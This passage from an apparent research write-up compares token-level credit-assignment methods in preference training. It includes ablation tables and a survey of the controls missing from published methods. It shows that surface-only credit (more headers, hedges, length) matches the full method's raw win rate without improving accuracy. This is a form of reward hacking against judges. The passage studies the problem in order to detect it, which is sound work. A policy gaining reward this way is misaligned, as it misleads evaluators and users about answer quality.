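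| Shuffled anywhere | 37 | 36 | 81 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 275 |
| Shuffled within token types | 49 | 40 | 82 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 355 |
| Surface-only credit | 50 | 39 | 82 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 365 |
| Content-only credit | 44 | 43 | 86 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 285 |

Training with uniform credit across tokens improves on the starting model in every measure of quality, so the full method has to beat uniform credit's 40%, not the starting model's 30%. Scaling the uniform updates up to the size of the full method's adds 2 points to the raw win rate but does not improve accuracy. Larger updates therefore explain at most a small part of the full method's lead.

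The full method has a win rate 10 points higher than uniform credit. Its responses make more accurate claims, but they also contain three times as many headers and twice as many hedges. The lead falls to 5 points after controlling for length and style.

Shuffling the weights across the whole response removes the whole gain, but this doesn't show whether the gain comes from weighting particular words or certain types of token. Shuffling them only among tokens of the same type removes the gain in accuracy but leaves the raw win rate almost unchanged. Emphasis on certain types of token is therefore enough to win comparisons, while accuracy depends on which content tokens get the weight.

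Surface-only credit matches the full method's win rate of 50%, but the resulting policy's claims are no more accurate than under uniform credit, and the second reward model shows no improvement. Readers could not tell this policy from one that had learned to avoid mistakes if a paper reported only the raw win rate.

Content-only credit has a raw win rate of 44%, 6 points below the full method. It matches the full method on accuracy, controlled win rate and the second reward model's score, and it produces no more headers or hedges than uniform credit. It is the better policy for someone who wants correct answers, although a leaderboard based on raw win rate would rank it lower.

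When tested separately, surface-only and content-only credit produce raw gains that total 14 points, compared with 10 for the full method. The separate gains need not sum to the full method's gain, because if a judge already prefers a response for its layout, also preferring its facts doesn't add another win.

### Controls in the published cases

The published experiments each include some of these controls:

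| Method | Source of credit | Surface feature affected | Control run | Control missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Reward model's attention | A final full stop, in one example | Sparse reward; uniform credit | Uniform credit in the preference comparison |
| P2T | Gradients of a process reward model | None measured | Equal credit within each step | Shuffled credit |
| DATC, by Hu and colleagues | Reward model's gradients and the policy's alternatives | Not counted, apart from length | Uniform credit; shuffled credit | Controlled win rates; second reward model; surface-only credit |
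| FACTOR, by Ma and colleagues | Teacher that sees what happened next | None rewarded by the environment | Uniform credit; shuffled tokens; longer training | Equal update size |
| MRTPO | Policy's predictions with and without a verifier's information | Format tags | Uniform credit; shuffled credit | Shuffling within token types |
| PRM training by Tiwari and colleagues | Process reward model's score for the solution | Wording; an empty opening sentence | Rephrased solutions after training | Rephrased solutions from before training |
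| RLCSD | Teacher with right and wrong hints | Connectives, hedges and length | Correct hints only | Repeated runs |
| RTO | Token probabilities of a DPO model | Length and style | Rewards moved to the end; controlled win rates | Uniform credit; shuffled credit |

The controls are strongest where a program or environment can check the result, as with FACTOR and MRTPO. None of the cases in open-ended writing, where a judge's taste has the most influence, combines surface-only credit with a check of individual claims.

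Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Researchers could use Hu and colleagues' existing responses to calculate length-controlled win rates, count headers and hedges, and get scores from a second reward model. Checking claims would take more human work but no new training. If the full method still leads after these checks, the most informative new training runs would be one with surface-only credit and one with a shuffle within token types, both on at least one model outside the Qwen family.
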